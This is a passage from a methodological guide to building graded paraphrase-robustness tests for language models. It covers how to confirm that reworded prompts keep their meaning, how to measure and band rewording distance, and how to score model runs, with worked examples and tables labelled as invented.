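A general language model can check the whole request against a standard the tester writes in words. Alkaeed and colleagues gave the 1,776 surviving candidates to GPT-5.2 and a medical model, MedLLaMA3, with instructions to reject any that changed the diagnosis, medication, symptoms, records or context. The models rejected 23. A clinician who had reviewed all 1,776 without seeing the models' decisions then rechecked those 23 and restored 8, leaving 1,761 accepted variants.

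About a third of the judges' rejections were mistakes, but the judges apparently caught all 15 variants that the clinician considered faulty. The clinician reviewed only candidates that had passed the entailment check, so there is no estimate of how many of the 224 that failed it were good variants.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, built a similar pipeline to study how often models succeed across different wordings of a question. It has four steps:

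1. GPT-4.1-mini rewrites the question, following a cue about structure or style.
2. A program discards candidates that share more than 80% of their words with the original, relative to the shorter of the two texts.
3. GPT-5 and GPT-5.4-mini judge whether the two versions ask the same thing, carry the same assumptions and admit the same answer.
4. An inference model must give an entailment score above 0.75 in both directions.

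Different models write and judge the variants, so the rewriter doesn't approve its own work. All three are from OpenAI, though, so they may miss the same problems, and a judge from another developer would be a more independent check. The judges' instructions cover meaning and answers but not whether one version is easier to solve.

Judge models are also sensitive to wording. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 judge models the same items under two wordings of the instructions and compared the verdicts with those from repeating a prompt unchanged. On average, rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks. A tester who relies on a judge to approve variants should therefore ask in more than one wording and look closely at any variant whose verdict changes.

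It may also help to ask the judge for a counterexample, an answer that would be right for one prompt and wrong for the other. If the variant has dropped the word "strictly", a good judge could suggest returning 4 for the list 1, 2, 2, 3. The tester can check this by hand instead of trusting the judge's general impression.

### Human raters

Automatic checks are usually compared with human judgments, which need checking too. Five annotators reviewed 1,072 pairs from Faghih and colleagues' pipeline, with one yes-or-no judgment per pair. They agreed with the pipeline on 96.9% of pairs from a factual benchmark, 97.7% from GSM8K (grade-school mathematics problems), and 98.0% from TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions).

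These figures are encouraging, but the annotators saw only pairs that the pipeline had accepted, so one who clicked "yes" every time without reading would have reached 100% agreement. Mixing in some deliberately broken variants would test whether the annotators were paying attention, and reviewing some rejected candidates would show whether the filters were too strict.

A small error rate also adds up when each question has several variants. Suppose that 2.3% of the GSM8K rewordings are faulty, as the annotators' answers suggest, and that the faults fall at random. The chance that a question with six rewordings has at least one faulty one is then

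1 − 0.977⁶ ≈ 0.13

or 13%. Faghih and colleagues call a question brittle for a model that succeeds on some wordings and fails on others, and for the median model about 20% of GSM8K questions were brittle. Faulty variants can't account for all of that, since a model may give the expected answer anyway, but they could account for some.

Subasic and colleagues used three annotators per pair of prompts and asked whether both prompts required the same evaluation task. The average rating was 76 out of 100. Agreement between the annotators was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78 and a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.81. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

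κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected from chance. Alpha makes a similar correction. Neither number says how equivalent the prompts are, because raters who all thought a pair was faulty would agree just as well. The 76 is the relevant figure, and it is harder to interpret. Every pair might have scored close to 76, or most might have scored near 100 while a few scored very low. Only the second case would give the tester a clear list of prompts to discard.

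Subasic and colleagues also ran a more direct test, in which ten freelancers did the judging task under the reworded instructions. Across 650 examples, their verdicts had a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.80. Matching verdicts under different wordings are good evidence that the wordings are equivalent in practice. The test is worth running because, in an earlier study they cite, paraphrasing the guidelines lowered agreement between annotators from 0.81 to 0.72, even though the annotators had confirmed that the task was the same.

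It is better to ask raters whether the changes preserve the meaning than to ask how similar the two texts are. Morris and colleagues advise against the similarity question because people may call two sentences similar when they differ by only a few words, even if those words change the meaning. For a robustness test, raters also need to say whether one version helps the solver more than the other.

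*A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) includes a useful control in which raters scored the similarity of some pairs of identical texts. These scores show how far ratings fall short of the maximum when nothing has changed. The researchers suspected that raters found it harder to recognise that two texts were identical when they were long film reviews than when they were shorter news items. The same is probably true of long prompts, so it makes sense to highlight the passages that differ and show raters the rest for context.

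### Tests and reference answers

When a task has an answer key or automatic tests, the tester can check a variant by giving it to a capable person or a strong model that hasn't seen the original prompt. If the resulting answer matches the original's key or passes its tests, the two prompts probably accept the same answers.

This check catches only the changes in meaning that its tests cover. For the list 3, 1, 4, 2, 5, the answer is 3 with or without "strictly", because no number repeats. That list would catch a variant that mistakenly asks for the longest increasing run of neighbouring elements, for which the answer is 2. To catch the missing "strictly", the tests must include a list with repeated numbers, such as 1, 2, 2, 3. A careful tester goes through the prompt's conditions one by one and, for each, adds an input whose answer would change if the condition were removed.

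Even if a variant has the same answer as the original, it may change what the model has to do to reach that answer. The Eiffel Tower variant and the question about the largest city in France would both pass a check that only compares answers.

A solver may fail on a variant because the variant asks for something else, or because the solver is sensitive to wording, which is what the test is supposed to measure. If the tester discards every variant on which strong models fail, the remaining ones will make models look more robust than they are. Someone should therefore read the variant after a failure. If several unrelated solvers give the same unexpected answer, the variant probably asks a different question, but if their answers all differ, it may be sound but hard.

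### Equivalence as an assumption

Even together, these checks can't prove that two prompts are equivalent, and Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge this about their own benchmark. They describe equivalence as a construct assumption, meaning it must hold for the score to measure what it is meant to measure. If two wordings call for different judgments, a judge that answers both correctly will be counted as unstable.

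In an earlier version of the benchmark, since withdrawn, one fact-checking instruction reversed the meaning of the answers. A judge that understood it correctly appeared to contradict itself, which inflated the disagreement measured for every judge in the study.

The current version has an automatic audit with four requirements. Both wordings must offer the same set of labels, and no label may mean opposite things in the two. Each wording must use vocabulary that belongs to its task, and the two can't be near-duplicates. All 20 instructions passed. But the audit would pass a pair like "understandable" and "easy to comprehend" if someone had listed them as synonyms. Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge that the audit can't show that two instructions ask for the same judgment.

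They also tried a model-based check but gave the validators' unanimous approval of the wordings no weight, because the validators had consulted the code that generated the prompts and the tests for equivalence instead of judging the prompts as written. A mistake in that code could have produced both a faulty pair and its approval. A tester can avoid this circularity by showing validators only the two finished prompts, without their labels or the instructions that produced them.

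The design does make the assumption fairly easy to inspect, because many items share an instruction and only the instruction changes. The statement, summary or passage stays the same, so the 880 items depend on just 40 pairs of instructions, which one person could read in an afternoon. Faghih and colleagues reword each question separately and have 6,596 wordings for GSM8K alone.

The assumption that a variant still asks the same thing matters more for some tasks than others. In *JudgeSense*, rewording lowered agreement by about 6 percentage points for factual accuracy and 18 for the coherence of summaries, which judges rated from 1 to 5. Two wordings can easily imply slightly different standards for a 4, whereas "factually correct" and "accurate" are less likely to differ in this way. Agreement on coherence still fell the most when the researchers reduced the scale to two values, which makes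 shifting standards a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

### Filters at the substantial level

Checking is hardest at the substantial level. With a light variant, a reader can check whether each of the few changed words keeps the original meaning. A substantial variant may have no phrase that matches one in the original, such as "strictly increasing subsequence", so the reader has to work out what each prompt requires and compare the two. A substantial variant also has more new sentences, where a condition could be left out.

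Automatic scores, like the meaning score that Bandel and colleagues used, tend to fall as the wording changes even if the meaning stays the same, so a strict threshold favours mild variants.

Suppose a rewriter produces 100 substantial candidates that all ask the same thing as the original prompt. Sixty are at a distance of 0.3 from the original and 40 are at 0.6, for an average of 0.42. If the filter accepts 90% of the nearer ones and 30% of the others, 54 and 12 remain, and the average distance falls to about 0.35. The level is still labeled "substantial" but now consists mostly of its mildest variants. If models do well on it, the tester may conclude that strong rewording is harmless, even though the filter removed most of the strongly reworded candidates.

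A filter can also make the opposite error and let through variants that change the question. Models then lose points for correctly answering the question they were asked, and the decline at the substantial level looks steeper than it is. A tester can't tell from the curve alone which kind of error has distorted it.

Filters can distort the light level as well. The light variant of the running example shares 15 of its 18 words with the original, or 83%, so the 80% overlap rule that Faghih and colleagues use would discard it as a near-copy. The rule makes sense for their purpose because they weren't building a graded test, but in a graded test, combining an overlap limit with a strict entailment threshold would narrow the scale at both ends.

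The choice of filter can largely determine a result. When Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's requirements for meaning and grammar, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. Many of the earlier successes probably came from faulty edits, though thresholds that strict would have excluded some sound ones too. They also found that TextFooler had appeared to outperform GeneticAttack because its requirements were looser. Under the same requirements, GeneticAttack's search method was more successful.

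A better approach is to use automatic scores to choose which variants a person reads. At the substantial level, a low entailment score is a reason to check a variant but not enough to reject it. If a variant is faulty, the tester should replace it with one that is about as far from the original, because taking the next candidate that passes would shift the level towards milder rewording.

### A checking order and what to report

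It is sensible to start with checks that need little compute and are rarely wrong, such as a program that looks for missing numbers, altered placeholders and unchanged copies. The next step is to check the variant against reference answers or tests, using inputs chosen to expose each missing condition. Two-way entailment checks and at least two judge models, preferably from developers other than the rewriter's, can then flag variants that need a closer look.

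A person should read every flagged variant, every substantial variant and a random sample of the rest. Readers should see the prompts in random order, without being told the rewording level or any model's score, and the set should include identical pairs and variants with deliberate faults. For each pair, readers should mainly decide whether an answer could be right for one prompt and wrong for the other, and whether either prompt contains information or help that the other lacks. At least two people should read each substantial variant so that the tester can measure how often they disagree.

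The tester then finalizes the set of variants before running the models under study. If a variant later turns out to be faulty, the tester must remove it for every model, including those that answered it as expected.

The report should give the number of candidates and rejections for each level. This example uses invented figures:

| | Light | Moderate | Substantial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 300 | 300 | 300 |
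| Automatic checks flag | 14 | 41 | 118 |
| Readers restore | 5 | 20 | 71 |
| Readers reject | 9 | 21 | 47 |
| Final rejection rate | 3% | 7% | 16% |

Here, discarding everything that the automatic checks flagged would have removed 118 of the 300 candidates at the substantial level, including 71 sound ones. A single rejection rate for the whole set would hide this loss. Alkaeed and colleagues publish counts for each step of their pipeline. A graded test should do the same and also split the counts by level. Faghih and colleagues describe their filters in detail but don't give rejection rates, so it is hard to judge how much the filters affected the final set.

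Readers need the counts, the thresholds, the names and versions of the checking models, the exact questions put to judges and raters, and the share of planted faults that the raters caught. Agreement between raters should be given both as a percentage and as kappa, because the percentage will be high whenever nearly all the variants are sound.

Finally, the tester can show how much the results depend on doubtful variants. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) compares two success rates for each attack, one from automatic evaluation and one that counts only the edits that human annotators accepted as preserving the meaning. A graded test can make the same comparison. If accuracy at the substantial level is 60% on all the variants that passed the automatic checks and 72% on those that every reader accepted, much of the apparent decline may come from variants that no longer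 ask the same thing, rather than from the model. The accepted variants could also be milder, so the comparison is informative only if the two sets are about equally far from the original.

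## Measuring the distance and setting the levels

After checking that the variants still ask the same thing, the tester needs to measure how far each one is from the original, because the level requested from the rewriter doesn't guarantee how much the prompt will change. No measure of distance has become standard. Some measures count changed words, some compare grammar or meaning, and some use human ratings. Two measures can rank the same variants differently, so the choice of measure affects what "light" and "substantial" mean.

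### Counting words

Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. For rewording, it makes sense to count whole words and divide by the length of the original:

d_edit(p, p′) = L(p, p′) / n

Here L is the number of word edits and n is the number of words in the original prompt p. The light variant of the subsequence problem replaces "returns" with "gives", "a" with "an" and "list" with "array", so its distance is 3/18, or 0.17. Deleting "strictly" is one edit, so its distance is 1/18, or 0.06.

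Edit distance rises quickly when a phrase moves. The moderate variant keeps the words "a list of integers" but puts them before "longest strictly increasing subsequence" instead of after it. Edit distance has no operation for moving a phrase, so the words have to be deleted in one place and inserted in another. Turning the original into the moderate variant takes 18 edits, which gives a distance of 1.00, the same as if every word had been replaced.

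Extra length also raises the distance. The 37-word control version given earlier repeats the original sentence exactly and adds a redundant second one. Those 19 inserted words give it a distance of 1.06, slightly more than the moderate variant's. The distance has no upper limit. *Compared to What?* also divides by the length of the original, and one extensive rewrite in it had a target distance of 571%.

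Dividing by the length of the longer text keeps the result between 0 and 1, but it puts the moderate and substantial variants in the wrong order. The moderate variant scores 18/21, or 0.86, and the substantial one 31/37, or 0.84.

Word overlap avoids the problem of moved phrases by ignoring order. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) defines lexical deviation as

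d_lex(p, p′) = 1 − N_C / N_A

where N_C is the number of words the two texts have in common and N_A is the number of words in both texts together. The figures below count each distinct word once. The original has 15 distinct words and the light variant has 16. They share 13 and use 18 between them, so the distance is 1 − 13/18, or 0.28.

| Wording | Word edits | Edits / original length | Edits / longer length | Word-overlap distance |
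|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Strictly" deleted | 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Light | 3 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Moderate | 18 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Substantial | 31 | 1.72 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Original plus redundant sentence | 19 | 1.06 | 0.51 | 0.29 |

The overlap measure puts the three variants in the intended order and is less affected by the redundant sentence. However, it would give a distance of 0 to a variant that used the same words in a completely different order. Wahle and colleagues measure reordering separately, with word position deviation:

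pos(p, p′) = (1 / N_C) Σ max{δ(W), δ′(W)}

The sum runs over the words the two texts share. For each shared word W, δ and δ′ are the relative shifts in its position, one calculated with respect to each text. For example, "list" is the 16th of 18 words in the original and the 9th of 21 in the moderate variant, so it moves from 89% of the way through the prompt to 43%.

Wahle and colleagues also report an "absolute token deviation", which they describe as the number of tokens added, removed or changed. (A token is the unit of text a model reads, usually a word or part of one.) But their formula only measures the difference in length between the two texts. It gives 0 for the light variant, which has three changed words but is the same length as the original.

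Edits can also be counted by character, which makes typos count for much less. Misspelling "integers" as "intgers" changes one of the original's 18 words but only one of its 110 characters. Counted by word, that typo is as large a change as deleting "strictly".

### Grammar, embeddings and surprisal

The syntactic distance introduced earlier counts the edits between two sentences' grammatical trees. If TED is that count, one way to scale it is

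d_syn(p, p′) = TED(T, T′) / (|T| + |T′|)

where |T| and |T′| are the numbers of nodes in the two trees. On the wordless, three-level trees that Bandel and colleagues compare, the light variant has a distance of 0, because it replaces a verb with a verb and a noun with a noun. Deleting "strictly" also gives 0, since the word sits well below the third level.

Tree distance works best on single sentences. The original prompt has one sentence, the moderate variant has two and the substantial variant has three. The tester has to choose a way to compare them, such as joining each prompt's trees under a common root, and use it for every prompt.

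For embeddings, the usual distance is

d_cos(p, p′) = 1 − cos(E(p), E(p′))

where E(p) is the embedding of prompt p. A cosine similarity of 0.93 is therefore a distance of 0.07. There are also models that read both texts together and estimate directly how similar they are in meaning. *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation* (2026) lists one of these, along with embeddings and both kinds of edit distance, as ways to measure how far each finished paraphrase of a coding task is from the original.

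Surprisal measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. If the model gives a token w_i the probability P after reading the earlier tokens, that token's surprisal is −log₂ P. The average over n tokens and the change between two prompts are

h(p) = −(1/n) Σ log₂ P(w_i | w_1, …, w_(i−1))

Δh(p, p′) = |h(p) − h(p′)|

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their surprisals are 1, 2, 3 and 2 bits, for an average of 2. If a rewording averages 3.5 bits, the change is 1.5. But two texts with no words in common can have the same average, so a change of 0 doesn't mean the wording stayed the same. Surprisal is therefore a poor measure of distance, though it can show that a variant uses more unusual language.

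The last option is to ask people to rate how different the wording is, perhaps from 1 to 5, and average their ratings. Human ratings can account for tone and sentence structure without a separate formula for each. They are expensive, though, and the question has to specify wording, because people asked only how "different" two prompts are may also judge whether the meaning changed.

### Amount of rewording and change of meaning

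Deleting "strictly" is the smallest change on every measure in the table, but it is the only one of the five that breaks the task. The amount of rewording and the change in meaning are separate dimensions. A good graded test varies the amount of rewording while keeping the meaning as constant as possible.

*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) shows that the amount of change in wording can differ greatly from the amount of change in meaning in ordinary writing. People usually reverse a statement by adding or replacing a word or two, but restate it faithfully by replacing most of the words. Reversals shared an average of about 72% of their words with the original (common words divided by all words), while full restatements shared about 6%. Word overlap would therefore rank the faithful restatements as much further from the original than the reversals, which is correct for wording but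 badly wrong for meaning.

Embeddings have a similar problem, although they are meant to measure meaning. In the same study, a reversal moved the embedding less than a faithful restatement in all 180 comparisons, by a factor of between 2.6 and 10.3. But the restatements also changed far more words. When the study separated the effect of meaning from that of word overlap, reversals moved the embedding more than restatements in 29 of 36 comparisons. This suggests that embeddings do respond to negation, but differences in the amount of rewording can easily hide the effect.

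Embedding similarity can miss a reversal of meaning even in long sentences that are almost identical. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives two versions of a sentence about research grants, one saying that funding "may" be available and the other that it "may very well" be. Their cosine similarity was 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98. *Sentence Smith* (2025) also found that embedding models often failed to detect when a word had been swapped for its opposite.

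More rewording doesn't necessarily make a paraphrase worse. *On the Evaluation Metrics for Paraphrase Generation* (2022) compared candidates with nearly the same similarity in meaning but different lexical distances. The difference in lexical distance had almost no correlation with the difference in human quality ratings. Distance alone is therefore a poor guide to quality, and a tester should measure it only after checking the meaning by other means.

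### Five kinds of rewriting on one scale

*Beyond Prompt Engineering* shows what happens when embedding distance serves as a scale for different kinds of rewriting. The researchers took 12,000 instructions for tasks such as coding, creative writing and mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each one twice under five strategies, for 132,000 prompts including the originals:

- Paraphrasing reorganizes sentences and replaces words with synonyms.
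- Added context surrounds the task with irrelevant material, such as historical trivia or fiction.
- A change of style turns the request into, say, legal language or casual chat.
- Added ambiguity inserts hedges such as "roughly" and conditions such as "if applicable".
- Surface noise introduces typos, odd capitals and irregular spacing.

The average distance from the original was smallest for ambiguity, at about 0.07, and largest for surface noise, at about 0.36. Paraphrasing and changes of style fell in between.

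This ordering is a problem for anyone who wants to use embedding distance to set levels. Typos and stray spaces moved the embedding further than a thorough paraphrase did, even though they leave the words and their order recognizable and most readers would still understand the original request. A likely reason is that misspellings break familiar words into unfamiliar tokens. Hedges are at the low end of the scale, even though they can change the task. For example, an approximate answer satisfies "return roughly the length" but not "return the length".

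If these five strategies were labelled by embedding distance, the hedged prompts would be light and the misspelled ones substantial. Distance is more meaningful within one strategy. Of two clean paraphrases, the one with the larger distance has probably changed more.

The study also compared the directions in which the strategies moved the embedding. The researchers subtracted the original prompt's embedding from each variant's and calculated the cosine similarity between the resulting vectors. Similarity between different strategies averaged about 0.22, where 1 would mean the same direction, and about 0.12 for comparisons involving surface noise. Two variants can therefore be equally far from the original but in quite different directions.

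The researchers also present a plot in which the strategies form separate clusters. This is weaker evidence, because the plot's two axes account for only about 14% of the variation between the vectors. The researchers don't name the embedding model when they describe the distance measure, so another team couldn't confidently place its own variants on the same scale.

### A budget for changes

Work on attacks against language models usually treats distance as a limit. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, a PhD thesis, defines the allowed changes to a text x as

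B_ε(x) = {x′ : d(x, x′) ≤ ε}

The set contains every text x′ whose distance from x is no more than a budget, ε. The thesis gives a suggested range for ε under three distance functions:

| Distance | What it measures | Suggested ε |
|---|---|---|
| Hamming | Positions at which two equally long texts have different tokens | 1–5 |
| Levenshtein | Inserted, deleted or substituted tokens | 1–10 |
| Semantic | One minus the cosine similarity of the embeddings | 0.05–0.2 |

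Hamming distance suits simple word swaps. If we treat words as tokens, the light variant of the running example has a Hamming distance of 3. The measure is undefined if "strictly" is deleted, because the two texts then have different lengths.

The first two ranges are counts, so the share of a prompt they change depends on its length. Five substitutions would replace more than a quarter of the 18-word original but only 1% of a 500-word prompt. Ranges set as a proportion of prompt length would treat short and long prompts more evenly.

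Unlike a level, a budget sets only an upper limit, so a set with ε = 0.2 includes texts that are almost unchanged. That suits an attacker, who looks for any small change that breaks the model. A graded test also needs a lower limit, or the substantial level could fill up with light variants. A level with edges a and b should contain the variants with a ≤ d(p, p′) ≤ b.

The semantic range from one study wouldn't be safe to reuse in another. A budget of 0.2 would allow the average hedged prompt from *Beyond Prompt Engineering* and exclude the average misspelled one. But Maloyan uses a particular embedding model by default and warns that a different one can change the distances, especially in specialized subjects. The thesis recommends using one model throughout a comparison or testing how much the results depend on the choice of model.

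### Comparing measures with human ratings

Researchers can test a distance measure by applying it to texts that people have already rated. Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026) did this in *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, for research on whether a model's explanations match its behaviour. In such experiments, researchers introduce a mistake into a question or the model's written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. If the mistake is too minor to matter, the answer need not change.

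A human annotator rated how strongly 96 questions and 96 pieces of reasoning had been altered, on a scale from 0 to 3. A 0 meant that the change preserved the meaning or was too small to interfere with the reasoning. A 1 meant a minor shift that left the original answer supported. A 2 meant that the change weakened or removed the support for that answer, and a 3 meant that it clearly shifted the support to another listed option.

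Le and colleagues then compared three automatic measures with these ratings. They calculated cosine distance with a small embedding model and surprisal with GPT-2, and they gave Gemini 3 Flash the annotator's criteria and one example of each strength. After setting aside the examples, they had 80 questions and their alterations left to test. The Pearson correlations with the human ratings were:

| Measure | Altered questions | Altered reasoning |
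|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance | −0.096 | −0.056 |
| Change in surprisal | 0.066 | −0.283 |
| Gemini 3 Flash as judge | 0.885 | 0.888 |

The negative correlation for surprisal came mostly from pure paraphrases. These had a strength of 0 because they preserved the meaning, yet they scored as large changes on surprisal. The researchers think the reason is that they had paraphrased every step of the reasoning, whereas most of the stronger alterations changed only some steps. Changing more tokens gives the probabilities more chances to shift. This is plausible, but the formula compares averages, so shifts in opposite directions would cancel out. The rewriter's style may also have been more or less predictable to GPT-2 than the original model's.

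Cosine distance could still be a useful measure of how much a prompt has been reworded, even though its correlation with the human ratings is near zero. Those ratings measured interference with the reasoning, and on Le's scale every faithful paraphrase scores 0, whether it changes two words or all of them. The correlation shows that cosine distance can't replace these ratings, but it doesn't show that only a language model can measure rewording. All the variants in a graded test should score 0 on this scale, so the test needs another measure to separate its levels.

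The judge model's good result also depended on having the annotator's own criteria. The method is still useful because a tester could write similar definitions and examples for amounts of rewording and ask a model to use them to rate the variants. The middle of such a scale would need the most care. When a second person rated 18 pieces of altered reasoning, their agreement (kappa) with the first annotator was 0.83 for those the first had rated 0 or 3, but only 0.19 for those rated 1 or 2. The samples were small, but people may well find "moderate" harder to recognize than the two extremes.

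The study also found a large gap between instructions and results. Earlier researchers had told GPT-4o-mini to introduce at least one mistake into a step of the reasoning. Le and colleagues' judge model rated more than half of those alterations in every dataset 0 or 1 for strength. For most of the models that had written the original reasoning, fewer than 10% of the alterations were strong. A rewriter asked for a substantial paraphrase may fail to produce one just as often.

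### Setting the levels from a pilot

A tester can set the levels by measuring a pilot set of variants before producing the rest. The invented data below cover six prompts, each with one variant at each requested level, and all the variants have passed the meaning checks. The distances are based on word overlap, as in the fifth column of the table for the running example.

| Prompt | Words | Light | Moderate | Substantial |
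|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| B | 15 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| C | 18 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| D | 25 | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| E | 40 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| F | 90 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.40 |

The individual distances overlap between levels, although the averages are well spaced at 0.17 for light, 0.37 for moderate and 0.61 for substantial variants. The moderate variants of C and F are closer to their originals than the light variant of A is to its own. The substantial variants of D and F are also closer to their originals than A's moderate variant is.

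When every moderate variant is compared with every light one, the moderate variant is further from its original in 33 of the 36 pairs (92%). When every substantial variant is compared with every moderate one, the substantial variant is further in 32 of 36 (89%). A result of 100% would mean no overlap between the levels, and 50% would mean that the labels gave no information about distance. Within each prompt, all three variants are in the right order, so the overlap comes entirely from differences between prompts.

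Prompt F is the longest prompt and has the lowest distance at every level. Suppose its 90 words include 60 distinct ones, 35 of which occur only in a passage that the rewriter must not change. In the substantial variant, the rewriter replaced 15 of the other 25 distinct words with 15 new ones. The two texts share 45 distinct words out of 75 in total, so the distance is 1 − 45/75, or 0.40. Without the fixed passage, they share 10 out of 40, and the distance is 0.75. Excluding the passage also raises the moderate variant's distance from 0.18 to 0.39 and the light variant's from 0.06 to 0.15.

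For this reason, it is better to measure only the part of the prompt that the rewriter was free to change. Length may still affect the distance, since long instructions tend to repeat common words. If distances fall as prompts get longer, the tester can set separate levels for short and long prompts, or use distances relative to what each prompt allows, as Bandel and colleagues did with their rewriter.

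After the correction, the tester can choose the range of distances for each level. For this data, reasonable ranges are 0.10 to 0.25 for light, 0.35 to 0.50 for moderate, and 0.60 to 0.80 for substantial. The ranges have gaps between them because if light ended at 0.30 and moderate began there, variants at 0.29 and 0.31 would get different labels despite being almost the same distance from their originals.

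Fourteen of the 18 variants fall within the band for their requested level. Three fall into gaps between bands, and the tester can discard them: A's light and moderate variants and C's moderate one. D's substantial variant measures 0.49, which is in the moderate band. The tester could relabel it as moderate, following Golsefid's practice of filing variants under their measured level. But the instructions for substantial variants let the rewriter change the order and replace technical terms. If D's variant differs from the other moderate variants in those ways, discarding it is safer.

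The tester then needs new candidates for A, C and D. Prompt A will be difficult because it has only 11 distinct words. Swapping one of them gives a distance of 2/12, or 0.17, and swapping two gives 4/13, or 0.31, which is outside the light band. For very short prompts, the tester may have to accept a single change as the light level or leave the prompt out of the test.

The tester should also check the order with people. For each prompt, raters can compare the original with two of its variants at a time and say which variant is worded more differently. Six prompts with three pairs each make 18 comparisons. Suppose the raters agree with the measured order in 17 and disagree only on prompt E, where the moderate variant turns a dry request into slang. That variant has a distance of only 0.38, but the raters find it more different from the original than the substantial variant, which has a distance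 of 0.60. The tester could replace the moderate variant with one in a more neutral tone. If such disagreements were common, it would be better to choose another measure and set the bands again.

Six prompts are enough to show the arithmetic but too few for a real pilot. A few dozen, covering the range of lengths and task types in the full test, would give a better idea of the overlap. The tester should then fix the bands and apply them to the full set before running any model. Someone who adjusts the bands after seeing the scores could create or remove a smooth decline by moving a few variants between levels. The final report should include the measure, the bands, the treatment of frozen text, and the number of variants discarded or relabelled at each level.

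### One number or a profile

A single distance gives a test one scale to plot results against, but it can assign the same value to quite different changes. Suppose one variant has a lexical distance of 0.6 and a syntactic distance of 0.1, and another has the reverse. Both average 0.35, although the first mainly changes the wording and the second mainly changes the sentence structure.

Bandel and colleagues average syntactic and lexical distance in one analysis but keep similarity of meaning separate. This makes sense for prompts too, because in a combined score a change in meaning would count as extra rewording.

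A profile should also include features that matter to the particular test, even if there is no formula for them. For the running example, a useful one would be:

| Variant | Word-overlap distance | Sentence structure | Style | Textbook name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.28 | Same | Same | Kept |
| Moderate | 0.65 | Different | More personal | Kept |
| Substantial | 0.71 | Different | Step-by-step | Removed |

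The moderate and substantial variants are almost equally far from the original when measured by word overlap. But only the substantial variant removes the textbook name, which could affect a model's response more than all the other changes.

However, a profile multiplies the conditions. Three levels of word change, three of syntax and three of style would make 27 combinations, most of which would need their own variants. Words and grammar also tend to change together, so some combinations would be hard to write. For most tests, the best compromise is to set the levels with one measure and record the others for every variant. If results fall at the substantial level, the tester can see whether those variants also became longer, changed style or lost a technical term.

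### Equal numbers and equal steps

Ma and colleagues label their levels 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which suggests that the steps are equal. In the running example, the step from light to moderate adds 0.37 to the word-overlap distance, while the step from moderate to substantial adds only 0.06. A reader might find the second step larger, because the moderate variant still names the problem, while the substantial one leaves the reader to infer it.

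The scale of the measure can also make large differences look small. In *Code Roulette*, Paleyes, Sendyka and colleagues (2026) scored their paraphrased coding prompts with BERTScore, which compares texts by their embeddings, and with Sacre BLEU, which counts overlapping runs of words. BERTScore ranged only from 0.95 to 1.0, while Sacre BLEU ranged from 0 to 1. A difference of 0.02 could therefore be nearly half the BERTScore range but negligible on Sacre BLEU.

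Equal increases in the amount of changed text do not necessarily have equal effects on a model's output. Paleyes and colleagues replaced an increasing share of the words in a prompt with synonyms and compared the resulting code with code from the original prompt. The similarity dropped sharply when they replaced the first 10% of the words, then declined slowly. When they instead replaced characters with those on neighbouring keys, the similarity kept falling quickly until about 60% of the characters were wrong. The same rate, such as 0.1, therefore affected the code differently depending on the kind of change. They tested older models such as GPT-4o mini and measured the structure of the code rather than whether it worked, so the exact curves may not apply to newer systems or to pass rates.

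Without evidence that the steps between levels are equal, the levels show only order. A tester can say that a model did worse on substantial variants than on moderate ones, but not that it lost a certain number of points per 0.1 of distance. Named levels are less misleading here than evenly spaced numbers. If a graph has distance on the horizontal axis, the tester should plot each variant at its measured value and name the measure on the axis.

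## Running the test and scoring it

Once the variants and their levels are final, the tester can run the models and score the answers. The choice of measure matters because the same answers can look stable on one published measure and brittle on another. Models that fail at nearly everything can also score very well on several measures.

### What to run

Every item (a single task or question) should appear at every level, with the same number of variants at each. Four or five variants per level is a reasonable minimum. With only one, the tester couldn't tell whether a model did poorly because of the amount of rewording or because of that particular wording.

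The model should also answer the original prompt many times. The tester compares every variant with the original, so an unlucky batch of answers to the original distorts every comparison for that item. Ma and colleagues draw 16 programs for each original and for each of its 90 variants, or about 239,000 programs per model. Running each original 160 times instead would add 10% to the total. For a problem that the model solves half the time, this would cut the average difference that chance produces between the original and a variant by about a quarter.

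All levels need the same temperature and other decoding settings, but the temperature varies between studies. Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, used a temperature of 0, at which the model always picks the most probable word. Ma and colleagues used 0.2. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, used 0.6 and collected 100 answers for each combination of prompt, item and model.

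These settings can change the result. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a rewording raises the probability of the right one from 0.49 to 0.51. At temperature 0, the model switches from always wrong to always right, although its accuracy under ordinary sampling would rise by only two percentage points. If another rewording raises the probability from 0.55 to 0.95, a test at temperature 0 shows no change. It is usually best to use the settings real users will have and to repeat each run. The tester should also hold the reasoning effort, output limit and system prompt constant, and send the prompts in random order so that a provider's update halfway through doesn't affect only one level of rewording.

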